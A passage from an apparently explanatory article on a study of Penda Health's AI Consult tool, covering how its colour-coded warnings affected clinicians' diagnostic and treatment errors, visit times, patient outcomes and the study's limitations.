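| Yellow | A bell that the clinician can open or ignore | 35% | 54% |
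| Red | A pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge | 46% | 68% |

The colours clearly helped identify errors in diagnosis and treatment. But a third of visits with a green tick for treatment still had a treatment error, so the tick was a poor reason to stop checking. The colours were almost useless for the choice of tests, with errors in about 30% of visits at every level.

#### Getting clinicians to respond

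Much of the work went into deciding when the software should give feedback and what should trigger a warning. When it gave feedback only after the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, clinicians had often already explained the plan and were uncomfortable changing it. Early versions also issued too many red alerts about missing details in the patient's history, so Penda relaxed the rule for those alerts. The green tick was useful because without it, clinicians waited to see whether a warning was coming.

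Penda tracked the share of visits "left in red", meaning that the tool's last check of some part of the visit was still red. At the start, this was 35% to 40% both for clinicians with the tool and for those without it, so the warnings were making little difference. Penda then fixed delays in the software and began an active rollout, in which colleagues coached clinicians and managers showed them how their own rate compared with others'. The share fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among those without.

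Errors followed the same pattern. In the first month, the reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors were small enough to be due to chance. In the main period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the coaching, since the software had also become faster and more reliable.

Clinicians also seemed to learn from the warnings. The share of visits in which the tool's first check marked at least one part red fell from 45% to 35% in the group that saw the warnings, but didn't fall in the other group. However, the clinicians who left the most visits in red did not improve.

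Ranking clinicians by how often they clear red warnings might lead some to change a correct decision to get a better score. One clinician complained that the tool kept marking injections red even when the notes explained that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep tablets down. Penda found no case in its safety reports where the tool's advice had actively caused harm, but there were only 12 reports, and a poor choice of treatment might go unreported.

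#### Time, outcomes and base rates

The median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. The tool prevented one treatment error for about every 14 visits, so preventing each error took very roughly 48 extra minutes of clinicians' time, although that time also prevented other kinds of error. Patients didn't clearly benefit. Eight days later, 3.8% of the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other group. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and about 60% of patients had no follow-up data.

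The error ratings have weaknesses too. Two physicians rating the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. The raters judged the written record, and AI Consult prompted clinicians to write longer notes, so some of the improvement may be in documentation rather than care. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

These results are hard to apply to flags on AI outputs, mainly because errors were so common at Penda. The reported reductions imply that the physicians found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool, so even random warnings would have been right more than half the time. Coaching might persuade radiologists to read flags on a product that is rarely wrong, but most of those flags would probably be false alarms.
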